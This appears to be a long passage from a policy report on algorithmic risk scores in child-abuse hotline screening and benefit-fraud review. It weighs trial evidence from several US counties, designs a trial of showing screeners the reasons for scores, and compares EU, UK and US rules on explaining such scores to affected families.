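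The random assignment also went wrong. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the tool, ran the software that assigned families, and a coding error overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers left out. After an attempted repair, the software began assigning siblings separately if no mother was listed, and moved the whole group to the score group if their assignments conflicted. Three such siblings had only a 1 in 8 chance of being in the control group, instead of 1 in 2. Grimon and Mills corrected for this by comparing children from sibling groups of the same size. Another 80 children switched from the control group to the score group during the trial. Under the least favourable assumption about children who had switched, the effect shrinks to 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.10).

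The findings on race are the least certain. The sample included only 170 Black children, and some comparisons include as few as 23. In the main analysis, which divided scores into a high and a low half, access to scores greatly reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children. In the analysis the researchers had registered, which used the full 1-to-20 scale, the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant.

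The trial still provides useful evidence. Its outcome data came from outside the agency, and the score made no difference in cases where a technical problem stopped teams from seeing it, as one would expect if the score caused the improvement. But one trial with results this close to the threshold needs repeating before other counties count on a 21 percent fall in injuries.

### Other studies of access to scores

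Researchers have studied similar tools in at least three other places. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated the Douglas County trial, which also produced the meeting transcripts. Haim and Vaithianathan compared morning and afternoon meetings in an unnamed western county.

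| Place | Who saw the score | What they saw | How researchers made the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larimer | Screening teams | 1-to-20 scores and a chart of removal rates | Random assignment of families |
| Northampton | Supervisors | A score beside the usual case records | Random access across 4,752 child referrals |
| Douglas | Screening teams | A 1-to-20 score and removal rates | Random assignment by team and day |
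| Unnamed western county | Leaders of screening teams | A 1-to-20 score, a colour and a risk band | Morning against afternoon meetings |

The Northampton trial lasted 14 months. When supervisors could see the score, children with the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or enter foster care, while little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities grew. Their abstract mentions a score but doesn't say whether supervisors also saw the reasons for it.

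Northampton's supervisors therefore seem to have acted on high scores, unlike Larimer's teams. More placements aren't in themselves a success, because the model predicts placement, and staff who act on a high score help to make the prediction come true. Fewer later reports are better evidence, but neighbours and teachers also have fewer occasions to report parents whose child is in foster care. Allegheny County's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the county stopped predicting repeat reports partly because they can reflect things other than serious abuse. The same objection applies to using repeat reports to measure harm.

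An undated local news story, *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, describes an earlier use of the county's tool. Supervisors saw the score on a dial with five colours, while the screeners who first reviewed reports did not see it. When a screener wanted to drop a report and the score was 8 or less, the supervisor didn't have to read the file. The score therefore determined whether anyone took a second look, a much larger role than it had in Larimer. The trial may have used a different procedure.

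Douglas County began its year-long trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid* page. Researchers randomised meetings instead of families, so a family could be in the score group one month and the control group the next. If a coin flip decided each meeting's group, a family with three reports would have a 7 in 8 chance of having its score seen at least once. This mixing makes it hard to measure effects that take months to appear, which is why Grimon and Mills kept each family in one group. Other researchers have since listed the Douglas trial among studies whose effects were uneven, modest or statistically insignificant.

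The morning-and-afternoon study is the weakest of the four. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a method that compares the gap between morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool's launch in December 2021. But they also report that the method was impossible to use, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling the two kinds of meeting apart before the launch. The study's headline sample of about 130,000 records is by far the largest of the four, but its main regressions use 6,845 records.

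This matters because the meetings differed in other ways. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both groups. Perhaps morning teams had always investigated more. With the fullest set of controls, teams with access to the score investigated fewer low- and medium-risk children, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The evidence on later reports is also inconsistent. In one analysis, use of the tool was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in repeat reports within two years, but another table shows repeat reports for 56 percent of children when teams used the tool and 51 percent when they didn't.

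One part of that study does test how an agency presents a score. The colour on the screen changed at four points on the risk scale, so Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below and just above each point. These reports had almost the same underlying risk, but staff saw a different colour and label. Investigations rose at the change from orange to red. They found no effect at two of the other points, and investigations unexpectedly fell at the lowest point. One or two of the four changes could show an effect by chance, but the result is a reason to test whether a display itself affects decisions.

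The evidence from Allegheny County comes from comparisons over time. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, found that decisions became more accurate for children whom staff screened in, though part of the gain faded. Decisions may have become slightly less accurate for children screened out. The study by Rittenhouse and colleagues also compares outcomes before and after the tool's introduction, and found smaller racial disparities afterward. Screeners received the score together with new rules about high scores, so neither study can separate the effects of the two. Neither study tested giving screeners reasons for the score.

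These results are less independent than the list of places suggests, because Rhema Vaithianathan was involved in several of them. Vaithianathan led the work on the tools in Larimer, Douglas and Allegheny, and co-wrote the morning-and-afternoon study and the Allegheny disparities study. According to the local story, the researcher behind Allegheny's tool was also behind Northampton's. In Douglas, outside researchers ran the evaluation, but Vaithianathan and colleagues arranged for them to do it.

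The unnamed county may also be one already studied. It uses the same two investigation tracks as Larimer and a model with the same 460 factors as Douglas. It is unlikely to be Larimer, because its launch date differs and 17 percent of its reported children are Black, compared with 3.6 percent in the Larimer sample. Even so, these studies test one family of tools and provide little evidence about another company's score.

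### When researchers did test the reasons

*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović et al., 2021) reports a direct test of explanations in Portugal's public employment service, where counsellors used a model that predicted long-term unemployment and gave SHAP explanations. The explanations made counsellors slightly more confident in their final decisions but had a negligible effect on the quality of those decisions.

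Wan and colleagues got a worse result. Their counsellors judged graduates' risk less accurately after seeing SHAP lists that mentioned college education. Zejnilović also co-wrote that paper, which locates its experiment only in "a European Union country". The two papers may well describe the same counsellors, so it would be a mistake to count them as two independent findings.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) provides a cleaner comparison, from medicine. In the study, 457 clinicians read short cases and judged why each patient was struggling to breathe. Clinicians working alone were right 73 percent of the time. From that baseline, a good model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with an explanation raised it by 4.4 points. The explanation was a heat map showing which areas of the chest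 X-ray the model had relied on.

The researchers also tested deliberately biased models. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The heat maps could have warned clinicians that the model was relying on the wrong parts of the X-ray, but most clinicians evidently didn't use them that way. These numbers don't apply to a hotline, because an X-ray heat map is very different from a list of past referrals. But a hotline study could use the same design, which measured the effect of the explanation separately from the effect of the prediction.

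Newer experiments with professionals, such as the 2025 policing study, mostly support the earlier finding that explanations can raise trust without improving decisions. In the 2026 work by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, technical checks didn't predict which explanations reviewers found clear, so agencies need to test the display that staff will use.

Before these, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the standard reference. It combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference. The experiments predate today's models and covered many kinds of task, so the averages are mostly of historical interest.

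More usefully, they found that combinations of people and a system tended to do well when the people outperformed the system alone, and badly when the system outperformed them. Grimon and Mills think this fits Larimer, where the agency kept the model's inputs narrow and staff knew that the allegation was theirs to judge. They also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the score, children would have done no better than they did when staff used it as advice, and investigations of Hispanic and low-income children would have increased.

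On this evidence, an agency should expect that showing screeners the reasons for a score will have a small average effect on decisions, and that the effect might be negative for some kinds of case. That is a good argument for a trial, because screeners want the reasons, but their enthusiasm doesn't show whether children will benefit.

### The missing trial

The trial needs three groups of families: one with no score, one with a score alone, and one with a score and its reasons. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the score, and comparing the last two shows the effect of adding reasons. An agency that already shows scores to everyone could leave out the group with no score and run the trial with a third fewer cases, but it would not learn whether the score is worth having.

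The two groups that see a score should have identical screens except for the reasons. If only the version with reasons includes the line "Not included: what the caller reported today", the researchers won't know whether the reasons or that line caused any difference. The Larimer findings suggest that the line could be more useful than the reasons. Staff in every group also need the same training, because otherwise the trial will also measure the effect of differences in training.

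Each family should stay in its group for the whole trial, as in Larimer. A harder problem is that a screener who reads the reasons for ten families' scores in the morning will have a better idea of what produced an unexplained score in the afternoon. This would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Grimon and Mills checked for a version of this problem and found no sign that seeing more scores on a given day changed how teams treated the control families, but staff probably carry over more from reasons than from scores alone.

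Assigning whole offices to one screen would avoid the problem, but it requires many offices. With only six, as Wan and colleagues had, ordinary differences between offices can be mistaken for an effect of the screen. A reasonable compromise is to assign individual families to screens and check whether the gap between the groups shrinks as staff gain experience.

Researchers should also balance the groups by staff experience. In Allegheny, Cheng and Chouldechova found that newer workers' decisions tracked the scores more closely, while senior workers investigated more reports even when the scores and other facts were similar. If one group had more of the senior workers, its results would partly reflect their experience.

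### How many children it would take

Suppose that 30 percent of children in the score-alone group later have an urgent hospital visit, and the agency wants to be able to detect a change of 3 percentage points when staff also see reasons. The usual approximation for the number of children in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

- p is the baseline rate, here 0.30.
- d is the difference the trial should be able to detect, here 0.03.
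- 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent.
- 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

This gives 7.84 × 0.42 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,660 children per group.

That would be enough if every child were unrelated to the others. But siblings share a home, so a second child from the same family adds less information than a child from a new one. The correction is to multiply by

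1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of children per household and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their outcomes. With two children per household and a correlation of 0.4, the multiplier is 1.4 and each group needs about 5,120 children. Households of unequal size push the number up further.

A three-group trial would need about 15,400 children. Larimer's trial took 17 months to reach 4,681 children, so a county of that size would need more than four and a half years. Several counties would have to run the trial together. By the same formula, a two-group trial as large as Larimer's has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 4.4 points and will often miss a smaller one.

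Other choices can raise the number again:

- **A smaller effect.** Halving the difference to 1.5 points quadruples the sample, to about 20,500 children per group.
- **Staff who don't look.** Larimer's teams recorded a score in at least 73 percent of the cases that had one. If staff opened the reasons that often, an effect of 3 points among the cases where they looked would appear as 2.2 points overall, and each group would need about 9,600 children.
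- **An outcome that siblings share.** A team in Larimer makes one decision for the whole household, so for the investigation rate the correlation is 1 and a second child adds nothing. The trial would need 3,660 households per group, or about 7,300 children.
- **Several main comparisons.** Testing all three pairs of groups gives chance three opportunities to produce a result. A simple correction raises the requirement from 5,120 to about 6,800. The researchers can avoid this by naming score alone against score with reasons as the main comparison before they start.

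### What to measure

Staff ratings of trust and helpfulness are easy to collect and worth having, but they shouldn't be used to judge whether explanations improve decisions. Explanations can raise both ratings while decisions stay the same or get worse.

Decision quality is the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. Agreement with the score is an inadequate measure because the purpose of the trial is to find out when staff should disagree with it. Removal from home is also inadequate because it is what the model predicts. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that a policy based on the score would have outperformed staff, but they judged both on how well each predicted removal, which gave the model an advantage.

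Hospital records are better than the agency's own because they come from outside it, although they miss most neglect that doesn't end in an emergency. Researchers can also have experienced reviewers judge a sample of cases from the file, without knowing the score or the group. Researchers should measure both how often investigators found a danger in the families that staff screened in and how often children came to harm in the families that staff screened out.

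Error detection needs a separate experiment, because nobody should plant false scores in live cases. Screeners could review 20 past reports in a practice session, five of which contain a fault, such as a foster placement missing from the model's data. Suppose they catch 40 percent of the faults with the score alone, and the agency hopes that showing reasons will raise this to 55 percent. If results from the same screener have a correlation of 0.1, the experiment needs about 48 screeners per group, or 96 in all, well under the 170 who took part in Larimer.

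The score-alone group is essential because Allegheny's staff made up for many wrong scores during the glitch without seeing any reasons for them. The researchers should also count how often screeners report a fault in a sound score. Otherwise the test would favor a display that makes screeners suspicious of every score.

Time is easy to record. Timestamps in the Larimer notes show that decisions took about 20 minutes on average, and access to the score didn't change this significantly. Reading a list of reasons might take a minute per report, or six minutes of staff time for a team of six. If the meeting stays the same length, the team has a minute less to discuss the allegation.

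The trial needs a separate plan for measuring disparities, because in a county with Larimer's population, a group of 5,120 children would include only about 180 Black children, far too few to detect any but a very large effect. It should include counties with many families from the groups of most concern. It should also report both investigations and later harm for each group, since a fall in investigations of Black children is an improvement only if their injuries don't rise.

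The researchers should publish their choice of main outcome, and exactly how they will combine any others, before the first family enters the trial. Someone other than the developer should run the random assignment and check it every week, because the Larimer error went on for about four months. The trial should last well over a year, because effects weakened after the early period in both Allegheny and the unnamed county. After a three-month pilot, an agency could approve a display that staff later stop reading.

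Managers should decide in advance what they will do with each result. If reasons make decisions worse, the agency should remove them from the screen that staff use during the meeting. If they make no difference, the agency might keep calculating them for supervisors and for families who want to challenge a decision.

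## Giving reasons to the people affected and to outside reviewers

A worker who can't tell why a case received its score can't properly explain a decision that the score influenced. Quoting the number gives a parent nothing to dispute, and leaving it out makes the explanation false if the number changed the outcome. Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Allegheny County, couldn't answer clients who asked whether the county was watching them because they had used public assistance. A judge once demanded a family's score, and the county resisted because it didn't want the number to influence the case.

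Grimon and Mills note that when staff screen out a report, the family often doesn't learn that anyone made it. Families who don't know about a report can't ask for the reasons behind the decision.

### Three documents for one case

A parent, an appeal reviewer and an auditor need different documents. The invented infant from earlier sections had a predicted risk of 27 percent. Suppose a caller says the baby has missed two medical appointments, and the team decides to screen the report out. After seeing the score, they reread the file and find that check-ups the family agreed to in January never took place, so they send an investigator instead.

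The parent needs a reason they can understand and challenge:

> We visited you on 6 March because someone told us your baby had missed two medical appointments, and our file showed no sign of the check-ups agreed in January. At first we did not plan to visit, but we looked at the file again because of a computer score. The score uses past records, including four earlier reports and an earlier foster placement. It does not use what the caller told us, and it does not show that you harmed your baby. If any of these records is wrong, you can tell us, and we will check it and write to you with the result.

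The letter starts with the missed check-ups because the parent may be able to show that they took place after all. It says that the score played a part, and it doesn't identify the caller. The agency should probably give the parent the letter at the visit or afterwards, since advance warning could help a dangerous parent prepare a story.

Someone who reviews the decision needs to know what the team knew at each point:

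> The team first decided to screen out Report 0412 (5 March), which involved two missed appointments and no alleged injury. They then viewed the score, which was 27 percent under model version 2.3. The main contributions were earlier referrals (+0.9), earlier placement (+0.8) and a child under one (+0.6). The score prompted the team to reopen the file, where they found no record of the January check-ups. They did not check records from other counties. Their final decision was to screen the report in, and the duty supervisor approved it.

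Staff have to write this when they make the decision. A week later, few people could say honestly whether the score had changed their minds, and the model's inputs may have changed too.

An auditor needs enough detail to recompute the score:

> Model 2.3, a LASSO logistic regression, estimates the probability that the child will be removed from home within two years of the report. The inputs saved when the score ran include four earlier referrals (average 1, weight 0.3), one earlier placement (average 0.2, weight 1.0), an age of 0 years (average 6, weight 0.05), and a value of 1 for being under one (average 0.1, weight 1.0). The remaining inputs are in the attached file. The total is −1.0, which gives a probability of 0.269. The attachments also include all weights, the model's accuracy by race and age, its known faults, and a log of changes to it.

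Most of this file is the same for every family, so the agency writes it once and adds the saved inputs for each case. The parent would learn very little from the file, even though sending it would be a kind of full disclosure.

### What European law requires

On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice reached much the same view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company behind the check must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard.

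The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For the infant, the letter could add, "Without the earlier placement on record, the estimate would have been 12 percent." The court also rejected trade secrecy as an automatic excuse. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

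This right already applies, but mainly to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it is unclear how far it covers advisory scores. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. A European hotline whose teams debated each report and often ignored the score would probably not be covered, but one with a default like Allegheny's high-risk protocol would be much more likely to be.

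The EU's AI Act goes further and covers systems that only assist a decision. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 13 makes developers give agencies instructions that let staff interpret the output, including its accuracy and known limits.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand those limits, guard against relying on it too much, and set its output aside.
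- Article 26 makes the agency assign that oversight to trained people with the authority to do it, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide about them.
- Article 86 lets a person whom such a decision seriously affects ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The first three don't apply to these tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the regulation took effect on 27 July. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which cover access to essential services according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Tools already in use may have longer, since the original Act gave public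 authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It belongs to Chapter IX, while the postponement of the high-risk rules concerns Chapter III. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed part of Chapter III. An agency could argue that nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027, and a claimant could argue that people can use it sooner. A court or official guidance will probably have to settle the question.

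Even after that date, it will be unclear whether Article 86 covers some advisory scores. The article applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, and Douglas County's teams usually reached an answer before opening the tool. A European team that worked this way could say its decision had some other basis. Annex III also lists eligibility for public benefits and services but doesn't name the screening of child abuse reports, so the Act covers a benefits office more clearly than a child abuse hotline.

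### British and American rules

In the UK, central government departments are expected to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. A score that only advises staff can be covered if it has that influence. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, each record has a short plain-language summary followed by details of the data, the model, the human role and the risks. The requirement is government policy, not statute, and it doesn't bind local councils, which run child protection in England. Departments can also withhold details that would help people cheat. Because a record describes the tool and not individual cases, a claimant can't learn from even a thorough one why the tool selected them.

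One test in British data protection law is whether a person had "meaningful" involvement in a significant decision. An official who can't tell why a claim has a high score, and has no other information about the claim, may struggle to meet that test even if they sign the decision.

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of a risk score. The main protection is the constitutional right to due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing and notice of the reasons before stopping their benefits. Federal courts applied this principle to cuts calculated by a formula in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, where Idaho had reduced the care budgets of disabled adults without properly explaining why.

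The decision to investigate a family is a harder case. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services department, told the Associated Press that if a case reaches court, there are lawyers on both sides, a judge and evidence. On that view, the score matters little because nobody loses a child because of the score. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, disagreed. He said the first decision is the most consequential because a child can be removed only once the family is in the system. Chor seems right about what happens to families, but it doesn't follow that the constitution requires an explanation at that stage.

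Other American rules are narrower. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test and monitor AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects, and to offer people a way to appeal. It doesn't bind counties, and an agency could argue that a score its staff often override isn't a principal basis for their decisions. Connecticut's 2023 law requires state agencies to list their AI systems and record whether each one makes, informs or materially supports decisions. That wording covers systems that only advise staff, but an inventory entry doesn't give the person affected a reason for the decision.

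### The Universal Credit test

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that could affect far more people than any child protection tool. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the model identifies Universal Credit claims for review and that the department says staff will make all decisions. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people. A Targeted Case Review checks whether a claim is correct. It may find that someone has received too much or too little, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*.

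In October, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had sent for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department replied that it doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

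The reply and the news report are consistent, because a review isn't a fraud investigation. But the word "directly" leaves out claimants whom a model selects for review and staff then refer for investigation. The promise that staff will make all decisions clearly covers the result of the review, but it's unclear whether it also covers the selection. Being selected is itself a burden, and a claimant may reasonably want to know who or what chose them.

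Most people reviewed before the test had correct claims. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that 20 percent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review, and they expect the scheme to reach millions in the coming years. If the new model works, a larger share of reviews should find an error than under the existing method. The department could publish this share for each method, and for different groups, without revealing how to avoid selection.

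An earlier model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has flagged requests for advance payments of Universal Credit since 2022. In a letter to MPs, DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected. Outside reviewers also need the number of flagged requests that staff approved, because without it they can't tell how often the flags were wrong. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the department's fairness analysis found the model disproportionately referred older claimants and non-UK nationals.

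That finding doesn't prove discrimination, since rates of incorrect requests could differ between groups. But it shows why a caseworker's review can't replace an audit. A caseworker who sees one older claimant's request can't tell that the model sends too many like it.

### What the Rotterdam model contained

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model is one of the few that outsiders have been able to run. The Dutch city used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and its list of inputs. The group published its findings with *WIRED* in March 2023.

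The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and details of people's relationships. Dozens recorded caseworkers' impressions, such as their view of a person's appearance or motivation. For some comment fields, the model used only whether the caseworker had written anything, so praise and criticism counted the same.

A list of reasons on a caseworker's screen would have been a poor way to find that fault. A line such as "caseworker's comments on motivation" sounds relevant, and a caseworker who remembered writing something critical would think it explained the score. To find the fault, someone had to see how the software turned the comments into numbers. Because the journalists had the model, they could also change one fact about an imaginary claimant and see how the score changed. They found that being a woman, being a parent and not speaking fluent Dutch could all raise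 it.

The city had stopped using the model in 2021, after its own court of audit warned about possible bias. It deserves some credit for releasing the model, since other authorities had refused to release theirs. The disclosure made the city look worse than those authorities, though nobody can say whether their models were any better.

### What auditors found in Allegheny

Allegheny County also gave outsiders unusual access. The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received records with names removed, the weights of several versions of the tool, and three months of live data from early 2021. Most of their analysis was about a version they call 2.1.

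Retraining the model without juvenile probation records lowered its AUC, a measure of accuracy, from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing only the markers for whether someone had ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain benefits lowered it by the same amount. Those markers apply to a family permanently. A jail marker applied whatever the charge, even if no court had convicted anyone. It applied to 65 percent of referred households with a Black member and 40 percent of other referred households.

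Removing the juvenile probation records barely changed the AUC, but it cut the share of affected families with a high-risk label by more than 10 percent. This is good evidence that choosing factors is a policy decision, because two models that looked about equally accurate treated some families differently. The comparison doesn't show which model labelled the right families. The "ever" markers explain only part of the racial gap in recommendations. Among referrals with at least five people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of those involving a Black household and 30 percent of the rest. Dropping the markers narrowed that gap from 17.4 to 15.6 points.

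The auditors found people whose recorded facts differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record. Scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had one. Private treatment leaves no such record, as an Allegheny caseworker had complained.

The county's rule for combining children's scores also affected which households were labeled high-risk. In one of the ACLU's examples, a report concerns a five-year-old with a score of 5, but the whole household is labeled high-risk because an older sibling has a score of 18. Under this rule, 33 percent of Black households would have been labeled high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. A parent who asked about the five-year-old's score would get an accurate answer that didn't explain the investigation.

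The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published. The county's replies to the Associated Press a year earlier concerned a different study, of racial disparities. Dalton called that study's scenario "hypothetical", because staff can always override the tool, and said the county was considering adding private insurance data. The model would then have more data on better-off families, which would address part of the behavioural health problem but wouldn't help a parent whose jail record never expires.

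Outside reviewers can also make mistakes. HRDAG's short public account, *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, lists race among the score's inputs, but the county had considered using race and decided against it. Published lists of inputs let readers catch such errors.

### Reasons for keeping details back

Agencies most often object to disclosure because they expect people to game the tool. The strength of this objection depends on who supplies the facts. Benefit claimants report their own savings, earnings and living arrangements, so a dishonest claimant could use a published threshold to decide what to write. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports the National Audit Office's view that the Department for Work and Pensions has to balance transparency against tipping people off. This risk justifies keeping exact weights and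 thresholds secret, but not accuracy figures or fairness results.

Parents have much less opportunity to game a child protection score, because they can't erase an old foster placement or a night in jail. But they can avoid services that leave new records, and Dalton opposed giving parents their scores partly for fear that it would discourage them from seeking help. This worry is serious, though secrecy may make it worse. Frank's clients already suspected that public assistance counted against them, and with a plain list of inputs they would not have had to guess. The tool had stopped using welfare payments and food stamps, but version 2.1 still included markers for past eligibility for some benefits. If getting treatment does raise a person's score, the county should reconsider that factor before it considers keeping it secret.

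Privacy is a better reason for limiting what a family receives. A household's score may draw on records about several adults, and a full explanation could reveal a former partner's time in jail or psychiatric care to a mother. The agency can tell each adult about their own records, refer to the rest only as "another person's records", and let an appeal reviewer see everything. The model's weights contain no personal information, but the training data does. Rotterdam accidentally released some of its training data inside the files for its charts, so an agency should check files for personal data before publishing them.

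Bruce Noel, who oversaw Allegheny's call screeners, was torn about sharing scores with families because the tool was so complicated. That is a fair concern about sending parents a score without an explanation, and an equally good reason not to give staff one.

Contracts are the weakest reason for secrecy, since an agency chooses to sign them. Under its agreement with the tool's designers, Larimer County doesn't disclose which of the published candidate inputs the model uses, so a parent who finds a mistake in a listed record can't tell whether it affected the score. The secrecy doesn't protect anyone's records, and most of the inputs are past events that a parent couldn't change to lower the score.

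Larimer's managers were more open about the scores themselves. In 2022 the county planned to share them with families if it kept the tool, and one manager, Thad Paul, called it "unethical not to". A family could then have received a score of 15 without anyone being free to explain what produced it. Douglas County said it would share scores on request, while Oregon did not share them.

Where details must stay confidential, the agency can still show them to an independent reviewer. British MPs proposed this when they asked DWP to share its fairness assessment "in confidence if necessary", as reported in The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets. When an agency buys a new tool, the contract can require the developer to give the selected inputs, the weights and a working copy of the model to any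 auditor or court the agency names. It can also allow the agency to tell each family which records counted toward its score.
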